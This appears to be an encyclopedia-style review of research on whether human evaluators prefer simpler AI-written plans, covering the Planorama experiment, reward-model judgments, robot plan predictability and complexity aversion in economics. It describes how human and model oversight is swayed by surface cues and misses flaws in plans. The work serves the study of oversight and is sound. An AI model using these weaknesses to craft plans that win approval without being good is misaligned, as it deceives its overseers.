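# Whether human evaluators prefer simple plans over complex ones in scalable oversight of AI

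## What is being judged, and when a preference for simplicity is a mistake

In the supervision of artificial intelligence (AI), a simplicity preference is a tendency to choose the less complex of two pieces of AI work. It matters because developers train AI systems on such choices. A person picks one of two answers to the same request, and training makes the system more likely to produce answers like the one chosen. If people favour short, plain plans even when a longer plan would work better, the systems trained on their choices will favour them too. Only one large study has examined this preference directly, by asking people to choose between step-by-step plans. Most of the other evidence comes from psychology, economics and experiments on related tasks.

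### Why training depends on comparisons

Many tasks have no scoring rule. Anyone can see that a robot has cleaned a table badly, but few could define a clean table in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, worked around this by showing contractors two short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asking which was better. In some domains people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for training. The researchers used the answers to train a reward model, which predicts evaluators' verdicts and whose scores then train another model. Because the reward model scored the rest, people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Developers now train language models with much the same method, called reinforcement learning from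 human feedback.

An evaluator, or judge, is the person or model whose judgment determines which of several outputs is better. A large language model (LLM) prompted to compare or score outputs is usually called an LLM judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an economic shift towards this kind of AI feedback.

The 2017 clips lasted one or two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to reach a verdict. A plan is much harder to judge. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, define a plan roughly as a sequence of steps or subtasks meant to reach a stated goal. Someone comparing two twenty-step plans for moving a company's accounts to new software has to imagine what each step would do, notice what is missing, and remember the early steps while reading the late ones, all without seeing the result. Leike, Krueger and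 colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, list reasons why people struggle to evaluate an outcome directly: the domain may be very technical or very complex, or the effects may arrive late. All of these can apply to a long plan at once. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point to people's gaps in knowledge, limited mental capacity and range of biases, and they expect direct answers to reflect mostly fast, heuristic judgement. Choosing the simpler plan is a plausible heuristic of that kind.

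*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts on 3,957 safety-related questions with known answers. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of them, and a strong AI model on 65.3%. The researchers deliberately chose material on which both people and models make mistakes, so these figures don't estimate everyday accuracy, and they don't measure any effect of simplicity. They do show that careful people working without help make many mistakes when the material is hard.

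Occasional misses would matter less if they were random, because they would average out over many verdicts. A bias towards simple plans would be more worrying because it is a systematic error, one that judges make repeatedly in the same direction. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some research tasks have no clear criteria and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. They expect the problem to grow as more capable systems produce more elaborate outputs.

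### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people, often with AI help, supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) consider systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), these methods share the idea of reducing a hard problem to easier ones on which human judgement is dependable. This often involves decomposition, which means splitting a task or question into parts that are easier to do or to judge. An AI system can decompose its own work into subtasks, and a supervisor can decompose the job of checking it.

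Three proposals come up often. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a difficult problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, which uses AI agents already trained on simpler tasks to help people evaluate the next, more capable agent.

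In each of these protocols, a person or a weaker model gives a verdict, which a preference for simple options could influence. For now the protocols are mostly research designs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production, whereas plain comparison of outputs is routine. AI help also does not always improve the verdict. One dataset used by Shi and colleagues contained detailed plans for AI agents, some of them unsafe. Unaided committees judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly, compared with 84.9% when a model broke the question into subtasks and suggested answers to many of them, and 81.2% when a model offered candidate verdicts with reasons. Accuracy on the safe plans rose with assistance. These comparisons between groups of raters do not prove that the assistance caused the changes,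 but they are close to the situation at issue here, in which people judge plans with AI help.

### Four measures of complexity

Plan complexity is how much a judge must take in to assess a plan. That can mean the number of steps, the length of each step, the depth of nesting (how many layers of subtasks the plan has), or the effort needed to check whether the plan would work. Leike and colleagues mean something like checking effort when they call one task "easier" than another, and they suggest labour or the number of insights required as possible measures.

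The measures can disagree, even for very small plans. Suppose a clinic has to move its patient records to a new database.

Plan A has five steps: (1) stop all edits; (2) copy the records of (a) current patients and (b) former patients; (3) count both sets; (4) compare fifty records by hand; and (5) reopen the system.

Plan B: (1) on Friday evening, run the vendor's conversion script on the live database and wait until it reports success; (2) on Monday morning, switch the clinic's system to the new database and delete the old one.

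| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 5 | 2 | B |
| Length of each step | 3 to 7 words | 17 or 18 words | A |
| Depth of nesting | 2 levels | 1 level | B |
| Effort to check | low, since each step leaves something to inspect | high, since someone must read the script | A |

An evaluator with half a minute will probably call B the simpler plan, but one who has to vouch for the outcome may well call A simpler, because the difficult part of B is in a script that the plan only mentions. B also deletes the old records before anyone has compared any of them. The claim that people prefer simple plans is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how simplicity is measured. For example, merging two steps into one lowers the step count but raises the length per step, without changing the content.

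### When favouring the simple plan is sound

A preference for simplicity is a simplicity bias when the real quality of the options does not justify it. Machine-learning researchers also use "simplicity bias" for a tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns, but here the term always refers to judges.

An evaluator who cannot tell which of two plans would work may still know that the shorter plan has done better in 70% of comparisons on similar tasks. Always choosing the shorter plan would then give the right verdict 70% of the time, against 50% for choosing at random. Such a record is plausible because each added step is another chance for error. Favouring the simpler plan is therefore a good use of the available evidence when the evaluator cannot judge quality directly.

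Suppose the same evaluator moves to tasks in which short plans tend to leave out safety checks, so that the shorter plan is better in only 40% of pairs. The same habit of choosing the shorter plan is now right less often than a coin flip would be. If length and quality are unrelated, the habit does no harm when two plans look equally good. It does harm only when it outweighs a difference in quality that the evaluator could see.

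One wrong verdict is therefore weak evidence of bias, because a sound rule of thumb will sometimes pick the worse plan. Bias depends on whether the weight evaluators give to simplicity fits the relation between simplicity and quality across the plans they judge. That relation can shift, since evaluators may have come to trust short plans over years of reading plans by human colleagues, while AI systems trained to win approval may produce a different mix of plans. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such training concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

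### A formula for the choice

A simple formula makes the trade-off between quality and complexity explicit:

P(choose A over B) = σ(α(Q_A − Q_B) − β(C_A − C_B))

Q is a plan's real quality, and C is its complexity on whichever measure is under study. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100%, and large negative numbers approach zero. The weight α is how strongly choices respond to quality, and β is the penalty for complexity. Judges favour simpler plans when β is positive and more complex ones when it is negative. If complexity is measured by length and the extra words add no quality, a negative β indicates verbosity bias, the tendency to rate longer answers higher regardless of their quality.

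Without its second term, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way since 1952 of turning pairwise wins and losses into ratings. Christiano and colleagues used a version of it to fit their reward model in 2017. The second term works like home advantage in football, which changes the odds of winning without changing how good the team is. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) uses the same comparison to explain why statisticians add such terms. Current chatbot leaderboards also add them. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes terms for answer length and formatting when turning visitors' votes into ratings.

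The values in this example are illustrative and come from no experiment. If α is 0.1 per quality point and β is 0.3 per step, and plan A is 10 points better than plan B but 4 steps longer, the quality term is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 and the complexity term is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Judges then choose plan A, the better plan, with probability σ(1.0 − 1.2) ≈ 0.45. Without the complexity penalty, they would choose it 73% of the time. Each extra step cancels out 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 quality points, so plan A would need a 12-point advantage to be chosen half the time.

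Adding judges does not help when each is more likely to choose the worse plan. If 101 judges vote independently and each has a 45% chance of choosing the better plan, the majority chooses it only about 16% of the time. If each has a 73% chance, the majority is almost never wrong. Making the judges more consistent does not help either. Doubling both α and β leaves the break-even point at 12 points but lowers the share choosing the better plan from 45% to 40%.

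The formula penalizes a fifth step as much as a fiftieth, though readers are unlikely to do the same. It also assumes that judges never answer at random, whereas Christiano and colleagues allowed a 10% chance that a person does so, however obvious the difference.

### What a clean test needs

To estimate β, a researcher needs pairs of plans for the same goal, so that the difficulty of the task isn't confused with the merits of the plan.

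The researcher also needs a measure of quality that does not come from the judges under study, because a bias cannot show up if quality just means what those judges prefer. For plans, the obvious measure is helpfulness, meaning how well a plan works when someone carries it out rather than how good it looks. Balepur and colleagues recorded people's accuracy and speed while they followed each plan. When nobody can try the plan out, experts can judge it instead. Bowman and colleagues describe a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do but less than specialists, and the specialists score the result only at the end. Their own first experiment used questions with known answers in place of specialists.

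The hardest requirement is to vary complexity separately from quality. Suppose the longer plan in every pair is better by exactly 3 points per extra step. With the weights above, the quality and complexity terms cancel, so judges split 50–50 on every pair, just as they would if they had not read the plans.

Votes on chatbot answers show how hard it can be to separate the effects of different features. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from a French government site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. When the number of headings was the only formatting feature in their model, an answer with one standard deviation more headings than its rival had 22.3% higher odds of winning. With bold text, lists, emoji and code blocks added, the figure fell to 9.1%. They also caution that a longer answer may be more complete, so controlling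 for length can remove real differences in quality. Huang and colleagues found that the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Once their formula included the models' ratings and the formatting, the separate weight on length was not distinguishable from zero in the first round of voting but was clearly positive in the second. None of these votes concerned plans, but the same problem would affect any set of plans that a researcher collected without controlling how they differ.

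When Arena, which runs a well-known chatbot leaderboard, introduced its correction for style, it acknowledged that what counts as a distorting factor is partly a matter of interpretation. Statistical correction also needs suitable data. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) tried to estimate how an automatic judge would have voted had both answers been equally long, but *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues that such an estimate is reliable only if every model has produced both long and short answers. For plans, the equivalent is to write four versions for each goal: good and short, good and long, poor and short, poor and long. Splitting one step into three, or padding a step with explanation, can make a plan easier or harder to follow, so the researcher has to measure the quality of the altered plan again.

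## What people choose when they compare step-by-step plans

Balepur and colleagues asked people to compare two plans for the same question and then carry one out. People favoured plans with fewer steps in both maths and trivia, but the shorter plans worked better than the longer ones only in trivia.

### The Planorama experiment

The researchers recruited 126 people from university courses and online forums to answer questions on a website called Planorama. Half of the 300 questions were school-level maths problems that take several calculations. The other half were trivia questions that require linking several facts, such as who built the castle named after the city where the author of *Species Plantarum* studied. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got wrong without a plan.

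A language model wrote two plans for each question, 600 in all. One plan for the castle question had four steps: find the author, find the institution, find its city, and find who built the castle with the same name as the city. The other plan had three steps because its first step was to find the city directly.

In each round, participants saw a question with two plans and picked the one they expected to help them answer faster and more accurately, or declared a tie. The website then gave them one of the plans at random and showed its steps one at a time. They had a calculator for maths questions, a web search for trivia, and three minutes to reach the right answer. The twelve best performers, judged on accuracy and speed, won a cash bonus. About a third of the participants skipped the comparison and did roughly as well as the others, so comparing plans probably did not affect the results.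 The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

The random draw matters because if people had always used the plan they chose, and capable people happened to prefer short plans, short plans would have looked helpful even if they didn't help.

### One score for accuracy and speed

The researchers wanted one number for a plan's effect on both accuracy and speed. Each person tried only one of the two plans for a question, since the first attempt gives away the answer. Simple averages could therefore have been misleading, because if stronger solvers happened to get the worse plan, that plan would look better than it was.

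They therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each exam question and the skill of each test-taker from the same set of answers. In this experiment, the "exam question" was a question together with one of its plans. The model gives the probability that a person answers correctly on the first try as

P(correct) = σ(g(s − d))

where σ is the logistic function from the choice formula, s is the person's skill, d is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and g is how sharply success depends on skill. Suppose that g is 1 and a person has a skill of 1. With a plan that puts the difficulty at 0, they succeed 73% of the time, and with one that puts it at 1 they succeed 50% of the time.

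The model also predicts that people take longer as difficulty rises relative to their skill. It uses times only from correct answers, because a slow failure might mean either confusion or persistence. Both plans in a pair answer the same question, so any difference in their difficulty, d, comes from the plans, and the plan with the lower d is more helpful. Balepur and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with accuracy alone, time alone and a plain average of results.

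### Preferred plans and helpful plans

The plan most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. With 150 questions in each subject, chance alone would typically move these figures by about four points, so neither result is clearly better than guessing.

Noise accounts for some of this. Each plan had fewer than ten attempts on average, so the helpfulness scores contain error, which pulls any measure of agreement with them towards 50%. Even a perfect judge of plans would have scored well below 100%. The better plan in each pair did lead to higher accuracy and shorter times, but the researchers used those same results to decide which plan was better, so chance alone would have produced some gap.

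Balepur and colleagues also tested whether people could predict which plans would help themselves, even if they were poor at predicting what helps others. They compared rounds in which people were randomly given the plan they had picked with rounds in which they were given the other one. Accuracy and speed were much the same, which suggests that people were poor at predicting what helped themselves too.

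### The weight on number of steps

To see what lay behind the votes, the researchers measured five features of each plan: the number of steps, the average number of words per step, the overlap in wording with the question, the variety of the vocabulary, and a standard readability score. They then used linear regression to estimate how differences in these features between two plans predicted differences in votes and in helpfulness. They did the same for AI models, both as judges of plans and as agents carrying them out. These are the weights on the number of steps:

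| What the regression predicts | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People's preference | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Helpfulness to people | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.20 |
| Models' preference | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.17 |
| Helpfulness to a GPT-4o agent | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.19 |

A negative weight means that plans with more steps got fewer votes or were less helpful. In maths, an extra step reduced a plan's margin over its rival by about 12 percentage points when the other features were equal. Votes and helpfulness are on different scales, so only the signs of their weights can be compared.

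In maths, people penalised extra steps even though the number of steps had no detectable relation to how well a plan worked, which fits the definition of a simplicity bias. In trivia, they also penalised extra steps, but there plans with more steps tended to work worse. The number of steps was still a weak cue in trivia, since all five features together explained only about 5% of the variation in helpfulness.

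The paper's abstract lists brevity among the surface cues that sway preferences but fail to predict helpfulness, although the researchers say in the body that short plans helped in trivia. One possible reason is that each trivia step usually meant another web search, which takes time and can go wrong, whereas dividing a calculation into more steps adds little work.

Average step length shows the same pattern. People preferred plans with shorter steps in both subjects, but shorter steps were associated with better results only in trivia. The regressions did not include the other two measures of complexity, nesting depth and effort to check.

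These weights are rougher than the β of the choice formula. The regression for votes has no term for how helpful the plans were. In maths this probably matters little, since steps and helpfulness were unrelated, but in trivia part of the −0.08 may come from people noticing that the longer plan was worse. The researchers have released their data, so others could add the missing term. They did not lengthen or shorten any plans, so step count may reflect some other difference between the plans. The helpfulness weight in trivia has a p-value of 0.02, but the analysis tested forty weights, some of which would reach that level by chance. The similar result for the GPT-4o agent, −0.19, makes chance a less likely explanation.

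### When most people picked the worse plan

Most users preferred the less helpful plan for 129 of the 300 questions, and Balepur and colleagues read all of these cases. One question asked which country the Auckland Aces' sport came from. The favoured plan told users to find the answer with a single search. When one user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page titled "Super Smash". The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it answered correctly.

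The extra step made each search easier, but that was hard to know without trying the search tool. The researchers conclude that some flaws appear only when someone carries out the plan. They base their account of what went wrong on one user's search, so it explains how a short plan can fail but not how often.

In one maths question, the first plan was neatly laid out but led to a wrong answer. The second was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. Every user chose the first plan, and the researchers suggest that the redundant step put people off the second.

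Other mistakes had little to do with length. One question asked how many three-pointers a basketball player made per game, given her points over 15 games. Most people preferred the plan that totaled the points first and then divided by the number of games, which the researchers describe as more familiar. Only 30% of those who used that plan answered correctly at first, compared with 100% of those whose plan worked out the numbers for a single game.

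The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts, by people and by the AI agent, to follow especially unhelpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent made a mistake in carrying out a correct step. In one case, the plan said to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica", and the user counted six letters instead of seven. Checking only whether each step is correct would therefore miss much of what makes a plan unhelpful. Simplicity also has some value, because plans that are easy to follow leave less room for such mistakes.

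### What the models chose

Balepur and colleagues gave the same pairs of plans to GPT-4o, acting as a judge, and to six reward models that scored well on a standard benchmark. In maths, GPT-4o picked the plan that helped people 58.7% of the time and users picked it 52.0% of the time, a gap of ten questions out of 150. In trivia, the rates were nearly equal, at 56.3% for GPT-4o and 55.7% for users. The reward models picked that plan 51% to 60% of the time in maths and 51% to 53% in trivia.

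In trivia, people preferred plans with fewer steps, while the models favoured plans with more (+0.17 in a regression that pools GPT-4o with the reward models). Fewer steps went with better results, both for people and for a GPT-4o agent that carried out the same plans with a calculator and a search tool, so the models' preference was the mistaken one. In maths the models showed no clear preference about the number of steps, although the researchers write in their summary that models prefer more steps, without limiting this to trivia.

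The models' choices were also easier to predict from surface features than people's were. In trivia, the five features explained 58% of the variation in the models' preferences and 14% of the variation in people's. Each reward model picked the plan that worked better for the GPT-4o agent only 35% to 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The six reward models agreed with one another on 73% to 91% of the pairs, which Balepur and colleagues attribute to similar training data, so their judgments are not independent.

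### How far the result carries

The plans were short, averaging 3.1 steps in maths and 2.9 in trivia, partly because the researchers told the models to optimise for speed by minimising the number of steps and keeping descriptions brief. Even the longer plan in a pair was therefore usually compact, so the results give little evidence about how people would compare a ten-step plan with a forty-step one. A larger difference might make people more averse to the longer plan, or it might lead them to see its length as a sign of care.

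The task also encouraged people to choose short plans. They had 180 seconds, earned rewards for speed, and might have to carry out the plan themselves, so they could reasonably suspect that each extra step would take time. When someone supervises an AI agent, the agent does the work, and the supervisor is mainly affected if the outcome is bad. An extra safety check takes little effort to approve, but the supervisor may still dislike reading it.

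The questions were small and had definite answers, which made it possible to measure helpfulness. Many of the plans that people will have to oversee are larger and have no definite answer. Newer models have replaced the 2024 models that wrote and judged the plans, so the findings about models may be out of date, though people's reading habits have probably changed less.

### Robots whose plans people could anticipate

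Robotics researchers had studied a related preference years earlier. They were concerned that a robot's most efficient plan might puzzle the people around it, so they tested whether people would prefer a less efficient plan that they could understand.

In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied robots that had to visit five or six targets in any order. The optimal robot took the shortest route. Another robot chose its first move so that an observer who saw it could guess the rest, even if this made the route longer. The researchers defined a plan's predictability as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first few actions will correctly guess the rest. To compute it, they assumed that people expect a robot to take short routes much more often than long ones. The computed probabilities correlated strongly (0.87) with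 how often people guessed right.

In an in-person test, 14 participants each steered a small robot that had to reach certain targets before a larger, autonomous robot did, so they had to work out where the larger robot was heading. Twelve of the 14 preferred working with the predictable robot, and they completed more of the tasks with it. The preference was sound, because a route that was optimal for the robot alone was worse for the pair.

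An online experiment with 200 people showed when the preference reverses. People who had to guess the whole route before the robot moved preferred the optimal robot, which they called "efficient" and "logical". People who saw one move before guessing preferred a robot that used that move to make the rest of its route clear. A third robot made two odd opening moves to make the rest of its route as clear as possible. People who saw both moves predicted its route at least as well as the other robots' routes, but they did not prefer it to the robot that made one such move, and some found its start misleading. All three robots visited the same number of targets, so people were responding to how easy a plan was to follow and not to its number of steps.

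Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, looked at a supervisor with outdated information. In their search-and-rescue scenario, a robot knows that rubble has blocked some passages and collapsed walls have opened others, while the human commander still has the old map. The robot can take the best route and explain the changes, or take a route close to the one the commander expects.

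The researchers showed routes on such maps to 27 people, who had to say whether each route was optimal and could give up a few points for an explanation. People asked for explanations much less often when the route matched their map, though they still asked about a third of the time. The matching routes had an average cost of 16 units, against 5.5 for the robot's own best plan. The experiment did not ask people which plan they preferred, but it shows that a longer plan can take less effort to check. The expected route was easier to accept because it required no new information.

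### People reviewing an AI agent's plan

Many AI agents now show their user a plan before they act. Reviewing these plans is closer to oversight than the Planorama task is, but the user usually sees a single plan and decides whether to approve or change it. Three experiments on such reviews did not compare short and long plans for the same task, so their evidence on simplicity is indirect.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in a simulated environment. Its plans had up to three levels of nested steps. Three of the initial plans were sound and three were flawed, and participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Among people who could not edit the plans, the share who trusted a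 plan ranged from 79% to 97% across the flawed plans and from 81% to 97% across the sound ones.

In one of the flawed plans, merging two transactions into one step hid a problem. The user had asked the agent to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. At least 80% of the people who could not edit this plan trusted it, and none of them got a correct result. Some of those who could edit it split the step in two, and 10% to 13% of the people in those groups got the right result.

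When participants edited the plans, they deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times, which hints that they preferred shorter plans. Some complained of too much detail, and one called the plans "far, far too detailed in an unnecessary way". Editing lowered the average quality of the plans slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, and all three plans that had been sound became worse. This is consistent with people cutting steps that they wrongly thought unnecessary. But deleting a step takes one click while adding one takes typing, and some deletions may have been part of a useful rewrite, so the counts do not establish that people prefer simpler plans.

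In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted errors in AI plans for writing tasks and asked 214 people to review them. One plan lacked an essential step, one had a wrong step and one had irrelevant extra steps. The experiment could not test whether a preference for short plans leads people to object to extra steps and overlook missing ones, because each error appeared in a different task and every plan after the warm-up had six steps.

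The study was mainly about prompts that make reviewers think before they approve a plan. People who had to name an assumption behind one of the plan's steps relied less on flawed plans, with no increase in mental effort. But participants rated a different prompt, which asked what would happen if a key step failed or changed, as more helpful. As in Planorama, people's judgments of what was more helpful did not match what helped them more.

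People do respond to correctness when plans are small and checkable. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. The tasks had similar numbers of steps, so the results bear on how people weigh quality, not on whether they penalize complexity. Participants judged 88% of plans correctly when the plans came from a conventional planner that was always right, and 76% when they came from a language model that was right half the time. They also trusted the conventional planner more.

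According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), some software developers check an agent's plan instead of reviewing its code because the plan takes less effort to verify. This is a different kind of simplicity preference, since they choose the simpler thing to inspect. It assumes that the agent will follow the plan, so they can miss mistakes that enter only when the agent writes the code. More detailed records do not guarantee a better check either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed the action logs of computer-operating agents missed small errors with large consequences.

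In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31.8% of software practitioners said that they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes the untested hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests in a session grows. If so, when a plan arrives as a series of separate requests, developers might scrutinize each step of a long plan less than each step of a short one, and might approve the later steps more readily. In Planorama, by contrast, people who saw two whole plans together counted length against them.

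## Why a judge with limited attention undervalues complicated options

People in the Planorama study marked maths plans down for extra steps that had no detectable effect on how well the plans worked. Research on gambles, visual judgement and causal explanation suggests three reasons a judge might do this: evaluating a complicated option takes effort, simplicity can look like a sign of truth, and people are cautious about what they cannot assess. Hardly any of this research used plans, so applying it to them is an inference, which is safer for some findings than for others.

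### Effort, plausibility and caution

Reading a plan closely takes time and attention, and a judge who stops early knows less about a long plan than about a short one. Carvalho and colleagues, in a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, randomly varied the complexity of an investment problem and offered some people, chosen at random, a simple alternative to solving it. Less-skilled participants earned lower returns when the problem was complex, because they often took the simple alternative even when the portfolio problem offered something strictly better. The researchers estimated how much money it was worth to these participants to avoid the effort of paying attention, and concluded that this could justify a large part of their losses. Opting out may therefore have been reasonable for them. Evaluators of AI plans are in a different position, because a bad plan usually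 harms someone other than the person who must put in the effort to read it carefully.

A judge may also treat simplicity as evidence that a plan will work. An explanation that requires one event is often more likely to be true than one that requires three, and a judge might apply the same rule to the prediction that a plan's steps will lead to its goal.

A judge who realises that they have not understood a plan may also mark it down for that alone. Economists study this kind of caution with the Ellsberg paradox, in which many people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of coloured balls than on one with an unknown mix. In *Ellsberg Paradox*, Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016) had people choose among a simple lottery, more complex lotteries with known odds, and one resembling Ellsberg's unknown urn. Their results support the idea that people dislike complexity itself, apart from unknown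 odds. De Clippel and colleagues found that aversion to compound lotteries, whose prizes are themselves lotteries, goes with aversion to unknown odds mainly among people who find compound lotteries complex. If plans work the same way, a twenty-step plan could make a novice cautious but not an expert.

### The noisy-evaluation model

A short formula describes what happens when a judge learns less about complicated plans than about simple ones:

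judged value = λ × true value + (1 − λ) × prior expectation

The prior expectation is what the judge would guess about a plan before reading it, such as the average quality of earlier plans for similar tasks. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the judge learns from reading the plan, and it falls as the plan gets more complex.

The formula follows from a standard result in statistics. Suppose the true values of plans vary around the prior expectation with variance V, and the judge's impression of a plan's value includes a random error with variance E. If the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve, the most accurate estimate puts a weight of λ = V / (V + E) on the impression and the rest on the prior expectation. The errors average to zero, so the formula above gives the average judgement. A plan that is hard to assess has a large E and so a small λ. If V is 100,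 an E of about 11 gives a λ of 0.9, and an E of about 233 gives a λ of 0.3.

The table uses those weights, 0.9 for simple plans and 0.3 for complex ones, with a prior expectation of 50 points. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Plan | True value | Calculation | Judged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, simple | 60 | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 | 59 |
| Good, complex | 75 | 0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 50 | 57.5 |
| Bad, simple | 30 | 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 50 | 32 |
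| Bad, complex | 20 | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 50 | 41 |

When both plans are good, the judge prefers the simple one although it is 15 points worse. The complex plan would need a true value of 80 to get the same rating. When both plans are bad, the judge prefers the complex one although it is 10 points worse, because the judge can see that the simple plan is poor but has learned too little about the complex plan to rate it far from 50. Even a complex plan with a true value of zero would be rated 35, which is higher than the simple plan's rating.

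If a simple and a complex plan have the same true value, the simple plan's lead is 0.6 × (true value − 50). The lead is positive for plans that are better than the judge expected and negative for worse ones. The model therefore predicts that judges undervalue good complex plans and overvalue bad ones, rather than always favoring simple plans. The choice formula with the penalty β assumes that each extra step reduces a plan's appeal by the same amount, however good the plan is. If judges behaved as the noisy-evaluation model predicts, a researcher who fitted β to mostly good plans would find a penalty for complexity, and one who fitted it to mostly bad plans would find a bonus.

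The judge in this model is behaving reasonably, since someone who has learned little about a plan makes the smallest errors across many plans by keeping estimates close to the average. But for any given pair, the errors still run in a predictable direction. With the variances above, about 61% of judges would choose the worse plan in the good pair, and about 95% would do so in the bad pair. A majority vote would make the worse plan even more likely to win.

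A judge who treats simplicity as a sign of quality expects less from complex plans. If the judge expects 40 points from a complex plan instead of 50, the rating of the good complex plan drops from 57.5 to 50.5. Some people expect elaborate plans to be better, and a judge who does might start from 60, rate the same plan 64.5 and choose it. Because the judge learns less about complex plans, the prior expectation carries 70% of the weight in their ratings, compared with 10% for simple plans.

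A cautious judge can be modeled as one who deducts points for remaining uncertainty. With V at 100, the judge's uncertainty after reading is about 3 points (one standard deviation) for a simple plan and about 8 for a complex one. A judge who deducts twice that amount rates the bad simple plan at about 26 and the bad complex plan at about 24, and so now prefers the simple plan in both pairs. The choice between two bad options can therefore help distinguish a judge who merely learns too little from one who also dislikes uncertainty.

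The model does not specify what makes λ fall. In an abstract for *Complexity and its Consequences*, a 2026 American Economic Association conference session, Xavier Gabaix and Thomas Graeber propose that a decision's complexity rises with the number of its components, weighted by importance. If that holds for plans, a plan with ten trivial steps might be easier to evaluate than one with three vital steps.

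### Choices between gambles

Economists have mostly studied complexity with lotteries, because they can calculate exactly what a lottery pays on average (its expected value) and can make it more complex by adding possible outcomes. Huck and Weizsacker (1999), in *Risk, complexity, and deviations from expected-value maximization*, found that people preferred less complex lotteries. But this preference was too weak to outweigh even the small differences in expected value between the paired lotteries, and in every task people on average chose the one with the higher expected value.

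Adding outcomes can also change how risky a lottery is, so a researcher has to separate the dislike of complexity from the dislike of risk. Sonsino, Benzion and Mador (2002), in *The Complexity Effects on Choice with Uncertainty*, did this with lotteries worth 107 points on average. People chose between a certain 107 points and a simple lottery that paid 80, 100 or 150. They also chose between that simple lottery and a complex one with six outcomes, equivalent to playing the simple lottery twice and averaging the results. Averaging makes the complex lottery safer, so someone who dislikes risk should prefer both the certain points and the complex lottery to the simple one. Of 120 people, 36 took the certain points but chose the simple lottery over the complex one, which suggests that complexity put them off. Only 19 showed the opposite combination. Sonsino and colleagues also concluded that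 complexity adds noise to choices and makes people more likely to pick an inferior option.

In *Heterogeneity in Preferences Towards Complexity*, Moffatt, Sitzia and Zizzo (2015) extended that design to lotteries with up to 27 outcomes and had 80 people make 54 choices each. They estimated that about 50% of people were averse to complexity, 33% were indifferent to it and 17% liked it. Some may like it because a lottery with more outcomes seems to offer more ways to win. The aversion faded with practice, and by the end the average participant was almost neutral. An evaluator who has compared hundreds of plans might likewise stop minding their length.

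That would not mean the evaluator had learned to judge long plans well. Georgalos and Nabil (2025), in *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion*, reanalysed the same data and found that a small set of rules of thumb explained most participants' choices better than models in which people weigh every outcome. One such rule is to pick the lottery with the highest possible prize. They suggest that practised participants may have found a strategy for which complexity no longer mattered. A comparable rule for plans would be to look only at the final step, or to check whether the plan mentions testing.

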